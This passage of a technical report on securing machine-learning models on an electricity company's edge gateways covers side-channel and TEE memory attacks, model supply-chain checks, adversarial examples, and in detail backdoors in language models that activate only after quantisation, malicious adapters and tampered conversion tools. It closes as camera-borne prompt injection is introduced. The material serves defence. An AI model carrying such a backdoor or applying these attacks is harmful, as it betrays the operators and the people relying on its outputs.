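Here μ is the average signal, σ² is its variance and N is the number of traces, with f for the fixed set and r for the random one. The further t is from zero, the stronger the evidence that the signal depends on the data. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage, though it doesn't prove that anyone can recover the weights. A value between those thresholds shows only that this test found no leakage with this number of traces.

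*No TPU Left Behind* describes a defence for the Edge TPU that needs no changes to the hardware. The developer trains several interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device picks one at random for every inference. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The random choice increases the variance at the bottom of the formula but leaves the difference between the averages unchanged. For V versions, the paper gives this upper limit:

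t ≤ K / √(A × (V − 1)/V × d² + B)

The distance d measures how much the two most similar versions differ, B is other noise, and K and A are constants for a given chip and number of traces. Going from two versions to eight raises (V − 1)/V only from 0.5 to 0.875. Making the versions less alike can therefore help more than adding new ones.

On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's highest t-value from 312 to 101 with 100,000 traces. The first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. With 20,000 traces and eight versions that differed much more from each other, the highest t-value was just above 4.5 in the second layer and 42 in the first. The paper attributes the first layer's leakage to the input, which the defence doesn't hide.

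These results need careful reading, because an attacker can offset added variance by recording more traces. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 units and both sets have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 traces in each set:

t = 0.1 / √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 7.1

The chip fails. A defence that triples the standard deviation multiplies the variance by nine:

t = 0.1 / √(9/10,000 + 9/10,000) = 2.4

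The chip now passes comfortably, but t grows with the square root of the number of traces. It reaches 4.5 with about 36,500 traces in each set and returns to 7.1 with 90,000.

The same rule makes the two published tests comparable. With 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, the unprotected second layer would score about 140 instead of 312. The stronger setting therefore cuts t by a factor of about 31 for this layer. An attacker would need nearly 1,000 (31²) times as many traces to get the same signal from the second layer, but less than three times as many for the first.

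In the same paper, protecting the first two layers of EfficientNet, a larger image classifier, increased the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds and reduced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. At that speed, a million inferences take about 17 hours, so a thief who has the gateway can collect a lot of traces. A company can replace an encryption key after a set number of uses to limit what an attacker can record, but a model's weights stay the same until the next update.

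A buyer should therefore specify the number of traces in the contract, for example by requiring t to stay below 4.5 in every layer after a million traces. If no supplier can meet that requirement, the buyer knows that the defence only delays an attacker and can decide how often to replace the model.

### Memory-bus attacks on edge servers

Some sites need more computing power than a gateway offers. Suppose the electricity company puts a server in each of 20 regional depots to run a larger model, and the model's vendor requires a TEE to keep the weights from the company and its contractors. The servers will probably have Intel or AMD processors, many of which are vulnerable to the memory attacks that researchers published in 2025.

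Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected generations of Xeon server processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) add the AMD processors they attacked.

| Attack | Memory type | Affected servers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Theft of SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
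| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon, AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Theft of Intel attestation keys and of signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The attacks threaten any edge server with one of these processors if its owner relies on the TEE and strangers can reach the machine, for example in a roadside cabinet or an unlocked depot. The gateways have no such processor but are no safer, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

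Theft of attestation keys is the most serious outcome. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date attestation status, then used it to sign false evidence. They could also pass the attestation for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors while running the work unprotected. In the depot example, the vendor's server would accept the false evidence and send the weights to a machine where anyone could read them.

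Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven says the hardware for it costs less than 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. After an unexplained visit to a depot, the company should therefore assume that the server's secrets have been exposed, even if an inspection finds nothing.

The main weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and no software update will fix this. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection to support much more memory, and they expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

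Operators do have some defences:

- **Integrity checks.** Intel (2025) recommends a memory mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on 5th-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It doesn't stop an attacker who only reads memory, as in TEE.fail.
- **A list of approved processors.** The vendor can release its keys only to individual processors that it knows are in secure buildings. A stolen attestation key from some other machine is then useless.
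- **Proof of location.** Some services now check that a machine is in a particular cloud provider's data centre. This suits rented servers better than a company's own depots.
- **Physical security.** A locked cage and an alarm on the case also protect a server on the approved list, which the list alone can't do.

Physical security isn't enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the root secret behind a machine's attestation key. The depot server still needs firmware updates and strict control of administrator accounts, and its owner should check its processor generation before signing a contract that depends on the TEE.

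### Homomorphic encryption

The R Street Institute also recommends homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Only the holder of the key can read the result. In principle this would make the TEE unnecessary, since neither Linux nor a thief could read the data in memory.

The usual objection to such methods is that they slow inference. Wang and colleagues call the slowdown significant, especially on mobile devices, but give no figures. If a gateway has to check one image per second and its model normally takes 19.5 milliseconds per image, it can tolerate a slowdown of about 50 times. A slowdown of 1,000 times would mean 19.5 seconds per image, long enough for an intruder to cross the yard. Any supplier that offers homomorphic encryption for such a device should demonstrate it with the buyer's model on the buyer's processor.

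Even a fast version wouldn't solve the gateway's problem. The camera produces a readable image, so encrypting it for the calculation doesn't hide it from someone who controls the device. If the weights are encrypted instead, the results are encrypted too, and the gateway needs the key to act on them, so a thief could look for the key there. Keeping the key on a distant server would avoid this, but the gateway could then no longer raise an alarm when the network fails.

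The method makes more sense when a device sends data to someone else's computer. The electricity company could encrypt its transformer readings, have an outside firm's server calculate the risk of failure, and decrypt the answer itself. The firm would never learn the readings, and an answer that took ten minutes would still be useful. R Street's recommendation suits that kind of slow, small calculation much better than live video on a gateway.

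### Choosing the protection

The right level of protection depends on the model's value and on what an attacker can reach. Each column of the table includes the measures to its left, except those it replaces.

| What needs protection | Attacker controls software only | Attacker can steal a device | Attacker also has a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | Signatures, no secrecy | Signatures, no secrecy | Signatures, no secrecy |
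| Private model that costs up to a few hundred thousand dollars to replace | Encrypted file, separate account for the inference program | Device key in a TPM, encrypted memory, tamper switch | Accept that theft is possible and prepare a replacement |
| Private model worth millions | Inference in a TEE that can use the accelerator | Encrypted memory, tamper switch | Keep the model in a guarded building and put a less valuable one on the device |
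| Images and messages | Encrypted storage, early deletion, few accounts with access | Device key in a TPM, encrypted memory | Leakage tests, shielding, no storage on the device if possible |

The gateways' vision model belongs in the second row, and a thief is the person most likely to want it. The company should buy boards that encrypt their memory and keep each device key in the TPM, but it doesn't need TEE inference at first. Someone who controls Linux on a gateway can already suppress alerts and forge breaker requests, which is worse than losing a $150,000 model. If the company later licenses a language model worth millions, the vendor will probably demand a TEE, and the company should then ask who pays for the extra hardware.

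## Checking models and updates before they run

Encryption and a TEE protect any model the company installs on a gateway, even a bad one. The company therefore has to check every model before release, and the gateway has to check what it received before loading it. A hash of the weights isn't enough, because a model passes through several programs and often several companies before it reaches the device.

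### From source to device

The gateways' language model goes through every stage. The company downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on old work orders and quantises it to 4 bits. It then compiles the model into instructions for the accelerator, signs the result and ships it to 2,000 gateways, each of which loads it into memory.

| Step | What an attacker can do | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
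| Download | Offer an altered copy, or a lookalike under a similar name | The publisher's signature |
| Fine-tune | Slip false examples into the training data | A record of who supplied each example, and tests of the finished model |
| Quantise | Tamper with the conversion tool, or plant behaviour that rounding will activate | A second, independent conversion, and tests of the quantised file |
| Compile | Tamper with the compiler or its output | A comparison of the compiled model's answers with the quantised model's |
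| Sign | Get a bad file signed, or steal the key | A second person's approval and a public log of signatures |
| Ship | Swap the file on the server, or send an old version | A signature check and a minimum version number on the gateway |
| Load | Swap the file after the check, or change the detection threshold | A hash of the copy already in memory, and of the settings |

Companies should check downloaded models more carefully than they usually do. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, holds more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The paper cites earlier research which found that models' dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked, so a company may not know that a model it downloads descends from one with a known flaw. Files in some older formats can also run code when a program opens them, so companies should accept only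 formats that contain nothing but data.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. Bills of materials for AI also list models and datasets. If someone finds a flaw in an image-decoding library, a company can search the list for that library instead of inspecting its gateways. But the supplier writes the list and may leave things out. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a bill of materials also doesn't show which site distributed a file.

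Many publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a free system, to show who approved a model and reveal any later changes. Sigstore also records each signature and the signer's identity in a public log (*Sentry*, 2025). A publisher that finds an unfamiliar signature under its own name knows that someone has misused its account.

Signatures help only if the recipient checks them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures on download is still a manual step. The electricity company should set its build server to reject any model that fails the check.

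Publishers also tend to sign too little of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model, which publishers often leave unsigned because they expect users to edit them. On a gateway, a template arranges the work orders and the company's instructions into the language model's input. Someone who can edit the template can change what the model does without changing its weights. The attack fails if the publisher signs the entire release and the device verifies all of it when running the model.

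Provenance is a record of how a file was made. SLSA, a widely used scheme for software, records who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of all the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For the language model, the record would name the public model, the set of work orders, the conversion tool and the build server. After an incident, the company could use it to find every release that contains a poisoned batch of work orders. The record can be trusted only as far as the server that wrote it, so the build scripts should not have access to the key that signs it.

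### Rebuilding a quantised file

Many users skip the conversion and download a model that somebody else has already quantised. The original developer's signature doesn't cover that file. Whoever converted it can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) argue in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who has added a backdoor can produce an equally valid signature. To confirm that the file came from the original weights, a checker has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

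Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. None recorded the compiler, processor type and compiler settings used for the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for them. The original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available for 148 of the repositories.

The missing settings matter because a compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This small difference can change a weight to a neighbouring value. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories and matched one using only the published descriptions. They matched seven on an ordinary PC processor when they also controlled the merging and copied the number of bits used in each part of the model. Turning off the merging worsened the one model they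 tested by 0.06 per cent on a standard measure of text prediction, which was within the margin of error.

Some converters first run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to find which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text, they got slightly different statistics, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the final file. A publisher therefore has to supply the statistics rather than only the text.

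A near match between builds isn't good enough, because the normal differences between them could mask random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, and the statistical test missed a targeted change. The electricity company should quantise its own models on two separately maintained machines with the same settings, and release a file only if both machines produce the same hash. To get an altered file released, an attacker would have to tamper with both machines in the same way.

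Rebuilding a converted model and comparing the bytes reveals tampering during conversion. It can't reveal whether the original model was malicious, because converting a malicious model faithfully gives the same bytes every time.

### Two conditions for releasing a model

In September 2026 Microsoft proposed that a server should release weights, keys or data to an edge device only after two checks. The server uses attestation to decide whether it can trust the software and hardware that will run the model. It also needs provenance, a record of where and how the model and the other files were built, to decide whether to trust them.

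With attestation alone, an approved gateway would still receive and run a model that a contractor had poisoned with false work orders. If the company relied only on provenance, a thief could replace the gateway's operating system without being detected. The server would still send the key because the model was clean and its history complete, and the thief would copy the decrypted weights from memory.

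Microsoft applies the same rule to the build server, because a compromised server can write a false build history. That server's software must also be verified, as must whatever verifies it, down to hardware that the verifier accepts. This is a lot for a small firm to set up, but a dedicated build machine with its own attestation, which few people can log in to, would provide most of the protection.

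The renewable leases that Microsoft recommends can cover models too. The company might set the key to the language model to expire after 30 days. On day 20 the gateway sends fresh evidence, and the server checks the gateway's software and whether the company has withdrawn the model. If the software passes and the model has not been withdrawn, the server renews the key for another 30 days. If someone discovers a backdoor in the model, the company withdraws it and the server stops renewing the key. In the worst case, a gateway renews just before the discovery, loses its connection and runs the compromised model for another 30 days.

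The vision model should have no such limit, because if it expired during a long network failure, the site would be left without detection. Expiry also works only while the software on the device enforces it.

Microsoft sells cloud and security products for this kind of work, and its article gives no measurements of cost or effectiveness. But the argument for asking both questions doesn't depend on those products, and the company could meet both conditions with the TPMs and free signing tools already described.

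### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

A model can meet both conditions and still be harmful. Its publisher may be malicious, or may have unknowingly signed a model that someone else had poisoned. The hardest case to detect is a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantises it (rounds its weights to lower precision). Rounding turns many different sets of weights into the same compressed file, so a harmless-looking set can share its compressed form with a harmful one.

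Early attacks of this kind on language models worked only with simple rounding. In 2025 Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that the more elaborate methods used for GGUF files were vulnerable too. At full precision, their altered version of Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 wrote secure code in 99.9 per cent of tests, against 71.5 per cent for the original, so a buyer comparing these scores would have preferred the altered model. After a common 4-bit conversion, the altered model's score fell to 20 per cent. Another version mentioned McDonald's in 0.6 per cent of its answers before conversion and 86.9 per cent afterwards. The team could also prepare one set of weights that worked against nine GGUF variants.

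An attacker who publishes a model doesn't control how others quantise it, so the danger depends partly on whether the attack works with different quantisation methods. Egashira and colleagues tested their attack on a smaller model with two other methods, HQQ and GPTQ. The share of secure code still fell from 88.4 to 13 per cent with HQQ and from 96 to 42.6 per cent with GPTQ, but the brand name appeared in barely 1 per cent of answers.

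*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors that quantisation activates, using four models of about a billion weights each. Two of the models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither swapped "friend" and "enemy" in any test. After quantisation, NLLB-200 swapped 56 per cent of these terms at 8 bits and 82 per cent at 4 bits, while M2M100 swapped 83 per cent at 8 bits and 85 per cent at 4 bits. The other two models summarised political texts, and after quantisation their summaries shifted to the right by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

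The team then prepared the models for one 8-bit method but quantised them with others. With a 4-bit method called NF4, NLLB-200 still swapped 46 per cent of the terms, but M2M100 swapped only about 5 per cent. With two other 4-bit methods, NLLB-200 also swapped only about 5 per cent. Changing the method removed almost all of the political slant. Switching methods would therefore have protected only some users, and nobody could have known which ones without testing.

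These figures come from single runs, and the military messages were synthetic. The altered translation models lost five to six points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, a drop that a strict acceptance test might have detected.

The attacker doesn't need to supply the whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (November 2026), describes a malicious adapter, a small set of extra weights like those LoRA produces. The main model was genuine, and the attacker didn't know how the victim would quantise it. The table gives the share of targeted inputs on which the adapter forced the attacker's answer.

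| Main model and task | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods used in preparing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, blocking unsafe content | 7.3% | 48–94% |
| Mistral 7B, judging the tone of financial news | 1.3% | 94–100% |
| Qwen3 4B, choosing which function to call | 0% | 88–98% |

The 7.3 per cent in the top row means little because a harmless adapter made the same error equally often. The adapters succeeded on 40 to 78 per cent of targeted inputs with 4-bit software that the team hadn't used to prepare the attack, but on only 12 to 16 per cent with an 8-bit method. The adapters' weights looked statistically normal.

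The Qwen3 result is the most relevant to the gateways, whose language model decides whether to request that a breaker be opened. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends this kind of attack to AI agents, which write text and also use tools.

A compromised conversion tool can add a backdoor to a clean model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, tampered only with the code that decides whether to round each weight up or down. On one image classifier, the backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared, while normal accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Checking the original model would not have revealed the backdoor, because it was added during conversion. But converting the model again with an untouched copy of the tool would have produced a different file.

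### Removing a backdoor

In June 2026 Yang, Tsai and Yu published QVec, a method for removing these backdoors without retraining, in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. It measures how far quantisation moves each weight, then shifts the original weight a little in the opposite direction before quantising again:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

W is the original weight, Q(W) its rounded value and α the strength of the correction. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.46 rounds up to 0.5, a move of 0.04, so QVec lowers it by 0.012 to 0.448, which rounds down to 0.4. A weight of 0.48 drops only to 0.474 and still rounds to 0.5. The method therefore changes the rounded values of weights that were close to the midpoint between two allowed values, which seem to be the weights the attack relies on.

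On Gemma 2B, a small Google model, QVec cut the share of answers containing a planted keyword from between 80 and 93 per cent to 0.07 per cent, at both 8 and 4 bits. It did less well in other tests. In one 4-bit test of a model that refused harmless requests, it cut refusals from 60.7 to 10.3 per cent, but adding random noise to the weights cut them to 3.7 per cent. For one 4-bit image classifier, no correction met the stricter of the team's two accuracy limits.

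Yang and colleagues designed QVec only for backdoors that quantisation activates, and they exclude tampered conversion tools. QVec still cut the keyword rate from 89.7 to 0.33 per cent when they tested it against an attacker who knew about the method.

A later comparison in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) was less favourable. QVec lowered four language models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 4.9 and 11.4 percentage points. Against a different type of attack, which plants a few extreme weights to distort the rounding of the rest, it reduced the success rate only from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent. The comparison used the same α throughout, so careful tuning might have reduced the drop in MMLU scores.

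Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, adds a small correction that restores the original calculation where the two versions differ most. The full form reduced the success rate of that attack to 0.3 per cent, and a compact form reduced it to 6.9 per cent. The full form increased average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which could be too much for a gateway, while the compact form added about 0.1 gigabytes. Nobody has yet shown how ReQOR performs against an attack designed to evade it. Both methods also need the full-precision model, so they can't repair a file that the company downloaded already quantised.

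Given these limits, the company should reject a model it has reason to suspect and use a repair method only as an extra precaution.

### Testing the exact file that will run

Dardini and colleagues say that testing the final quantised models would have exposed the bad behaviour in all their experiments. The company should test the exact file that the gateways will run, on the hardware that will run it, record the file's hash with the results, and then sign only that hash. If someone quantises the model again, even with a newer version of the same tool, the hash changes and the old results no longer apply. A new accelerator driver can alter the model's answers without changing the file, so it should also trigger a retest.

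A spare gateway can run the vision model on 10,000 test images in just over three minutes, at 19.5 milliseconds per image. Labelling those images takes far longer, but the company can reuse the labelled set for every release.

Overall accuracy is a poor pass mark, because a backdoor may affect only one kind of input. Li and colleagues instead give the same questions to the model before and after quantisation and count the new errors separately for each group of questions:

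H = answers that were right before and wrong after ÷ questions in the group

Suppose the language model sorts crews' messages into ten types, and the company tests it with 60 messages of each type. A backdoor makes the quantised model misclassify 30 of the 60 messages about a person near live equipment. Overall accuracy falls by 5 percentage points (30 of 600 messages), which could be mistaken for ordinary rounding loss, but H for that type is 50 per cent. With the 12.5 per cent tolerance that Li and colleagues used for their safety task, eight new errors in the 60 messages of one type are enough to reject the model.

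The test caught the malicious adapters every time in 14 of 15 combinations of task and method, and 99 per cent of the time in the other. It wrongly rejected harmless adapters in at most 4 per cent of trials. Retraining the malicious adapters with up to 256 trusted examples on the quantised model reduced the average success rate to below 6 per cent for every task.

These attacks affected a whole class of ordinary inputs, which a good test set will contain. A backdoor triggered by one odd phrase or a particular sticker on a helmet could pass testing, since nobody can test every phrase and sticker. The company still needs to know where its models, data and tools came from, and to limit what the model can do in case a test has missed something.

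### Learning on the device

So far the company has had a finished model to test, but it won't if the gateways keep learning at their sites. Suppose each gateway retrains its vision model every night on alerts that the control room has marked as false. An intruder could hang a dummy in work overalls on the fence every evening for a month. Operators would correctly mark each alert as false, and the model might learn to ignore people in overalls.

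Local learning also undermines signatures because it changes the weights every night. Their hash then no longer matches the approved one, and the verifier can't distinguish learning from an attack. Microsoft's scheme reports such changes as deviations from the approved state instead of silently accepting them as the new standard. The simplest way to apply this is to keep the signed model fixed and let the gateway adjust only a few settings within narrow limits, such as its correction for poor light. If the weights have to change, the gateway should test each new version on a fixed set of signed images and return to the approved model if the new version fails.

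### Federated learning and robust averaging

In federated learning, the gateways send model updates to a server that merges them, so a poisoned update from one site can affect all the others. An attacker can stage scenes in front of a camera, feed false images to a stolen gateway or forge an update. Attestation makes forgery harder, but a gateway running approved software will still learn from a staged scene and send an authentic update.

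How much damage one gateway can do depends on how the server merges the updates. Suppose five gateways send changes to the same weight, measured in thousandths. Four honest ones send 1, 2, 2 and 3, and an attacker sends 100. The mean is 108 ÷ 5 = 21.6, more than ten times the honest gateways' average of 2. The median, or middle value, is 2, the same as it would be without the attacker. Robust averaging means using a median or a similar rule that limits the influence of extreme values.

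A median fails when attackers control about half of the gateways. If three of the five propose 100, the median is 100. Across the fleet of 2,000, an attacker would need 1,000 gateways. If the company merged updates separately for a region with 21 gateways, 11 would be enough. The server must also stop an attacker from enrolling fake gateways, which is much easier than stealing real ones.

Attackers can also shift the median gradually with values that look normal. Suppose the honest gateways propose changing a weight by 1, 2 and 3 thousandths, and two attackers both propose 1 thousandth. The median falls from 2 thousandths to 1, and after 100 such rounds the weight is 100 thousandths away from where it should be.

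Taking the median can also discard useful information from honest gateways. Suppose three gateways in mild areas send values of 1, 2 and 2, while two in the mountains have learned to recognise people in snow and send 9 and 10. The median is 2, so the merged model learns almost nothing about snow. The server has no simple way to distinguish an unusual site from an attacker. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which protects privacy but prevents the server from computing an ordinary median.

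The company should therefore treat each merged model as a new release and quantise, test and sign it like any other. It has little reason to use federated learning, because it owns all the cameras. It can collect a few thousand images from the sites, have someone check the labels and retrain the model centrally. Federated learning makes much more sense for a group of hospitals that can't share patients' scans.

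## Handling malicious inputs and limiting the model's actions

A gateway running approved software and a clean model can still make a mistake because of what someone wears in front of its camera or writes in a work order. Better training makes such attacks harder, but no known method rules them out. The electricity company therefore also has to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

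### How a small change fools a model

An adversarial example can fool a model with a change too small for a person to notice, because the attacker tailors the change to the model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, typically 0.001 in size, and adds the results to get a score for "person". If an attacker changes every number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.004.

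Real models are more complicated, but the method is similar. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how changing each number in the image affects the model's error, then adjust all the numbers to increase that error. An attacker without the weights can prepare the change on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes by including them in its training. The developer looks for weights that solve this problem:

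min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, x is an image, y is the correct answer and δ is the attacker's change. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε limits the size of the change, most often by letting each pixel value change by at most ε. The inner part finds the most harmful change for the current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the harm.

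Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it:

1. They start with a small random change to the image.
2. They calculate how the loss responds to each number.
3. They move every number slightly in the direction that increases the loss, without exceeding ε.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, often about ten times, then train the model on the result.

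Each repetition takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so with ten repetitions and the final step, training takes about 11 times as long. The gateway's work doesn't increase, because the trained model stays the same size. Testing also takes a lot of computing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that creating a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the model, and its tests used only a quarter of the available images for two datasets to save computing time.

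### How well it works

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images of ten kinds of object, the attacks may change each colour value in a pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. On ImageNet, which has larger images of 1,000 kinds of object, the limit is 4 steps.

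| Test | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-ranked robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| ImageNet | Highest-ranked robust model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

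The two ResNet-50 rows give the fairest comparison of how much robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images, since the architecture is the same. The highest-ranked ImageNet model beats the standard ResNet-50 even on ordinary images, but it also has a different and larger design. *VanillaBench* (2026) warns that comparisons across architectures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

The ranking has barely changed recently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same leaders in June 2026, and in July *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, none published after 2024. Newer methods may exist that nobody has submitted.

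The results are discouraging for small devices. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, more than twice as many as the gateways' vision model, and it still fails on three in four ImageNet pictures under attack. The gateways may do better, because finding a person is easier than telling 1,000 kinds of object apart. The company has to measure their accuracy under attack on its own images, using the 8-bit copy of the model that the gateways will run.

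Adversarial training can be made faster, but the faster methods seem to give weaker protection. Two of the models in *RobustBench* come from papers on fast adversarial training, and both classify about 44 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. A model with the same small architecture reaches 58.5 per cent, though its developers also used a large number of generated images.

### Protection against the wrong change

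A model trained with the formula above learns to resist only changes within its set limit. A patterned shirt alters a few thousand pixels by far more than 8 brightness steps, so a high score in *RobustBench* is little evidence that a model can resist it. Changes that seem similar can also affect a model differently. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that the robustness of ten models was an average of 23.5 percentage points lower when it counted the worst result across several ways of measuring a change.

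Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model got 74.4 per cent right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, but a company with substations in foggy valleys should test a model in fog before accepting it as robust.

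For the gateways, it makes more sense to train against the changes an intruder could make. The formula stays the same, but the permitted δ becomes any pattern within a patch on a person's clothing. The company can print the worst patterns it finds, photograph staff wearing them at several sites and add the pictures to the training data. A pattern or disguise that nobody thought of may still work.

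Buyers should ask suppliers which input changes they tested, how large the changes were and which attacks they used. *RobustBench* normally excludes defences that add randomness to the model, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee, because randomness often just makes it harder for an attack to calculate the right change.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is such a defence. The device makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Two images that differ only slightly produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much between them. No change shorter than the radius R can alter the answer:

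R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise has standard deviation σ. The most common answer has probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the only other answer is "no person", then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

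The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an image moves each by about a fifth of one brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3 = 1.73, more than five times the 0.32 radius, so the guarantee, though mathematically sound, doesn't extend to a sticker or a shirt.

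The method is also slow, because the device has to estimate p_A from many votes. If the model gives the same answer for 900 of 1,000 copies, p_A is at least 0.87 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which lowers the radius to 0.28. At 10 milliseconds per pass, 1,000 passes take 10 seconds, during which a walking intruder covers about 14 metres. With 100 passes the answer takes one second, but the same 90 per cent majority guarantees a radius of only 0.19. More noise would increase the radius for a given majority, but the model would also make more mistakes.

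Smoothing is too slow for live video on a gateway. It could suit a task with no deadline, such as sorting yesterday's photographs of transformers by visible damage.

### Tests on production cars

Most published attacks on vision models target research models. Traffic-sign recognition is an exception, because researchers can rent a car and drive it past an altered sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a speed limit sign from the car. They had no access to the cars' own recognition models, so they designed the stickers using two public ones.

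Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop sign detection, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered a sign after a brief glimpse. When the team displayed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still reacted when they reached its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the camera at every moment when it could detect the sign, whereas making a false sign appear requires fooling it only once.

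In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the easier direction of attack, using an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a model recognises as a traffic sign. Only 21 per cent of 121 people surveyed took the pictures for the real sign. Two production cars each drove past ten times in each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. Their displays showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97 per cent of runs.

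Neither team measured whether a real car braked, but in a simulation by Ma and colleagues, the car made an unnecessary emergency stop in all ten runs. A research model recognised their false stop sign in 85.4 per cent of images on sunny days but 47.8 per cent at night.

These results suggest that a gateway should send an alert when it detects a person in any single image and keep the alert active until an operator clears it. If a pattern hides a person in 90 per cent of images and each image is independent, the chance of the person staying hidden in ten images is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The true chance is higher, because a pattern that works at one moment will probably work a fraction of a second later, but this does not change the recommendation.

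The same rule would be dangerous for breaker requests, since a single false detection would trigger one. If a misleading object looks like a person in half of the images, at least one image in ten will almost certainly produce a false detection. Requiring detections in at least eight of ten images reduces the chance of a false request to 5.5 per cent, again assuming independence. The company can therefore use a lenient rule for alerts and a strict one for breaker requests.

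### Instructions in the camera's view

Prompt injection is a different attack, which works on models that can read text in images. Developers now use vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to plan robots' movements. Anyone who can place a printed note in a robot's view can therefore attempt prompt injection without touching the robot's software.

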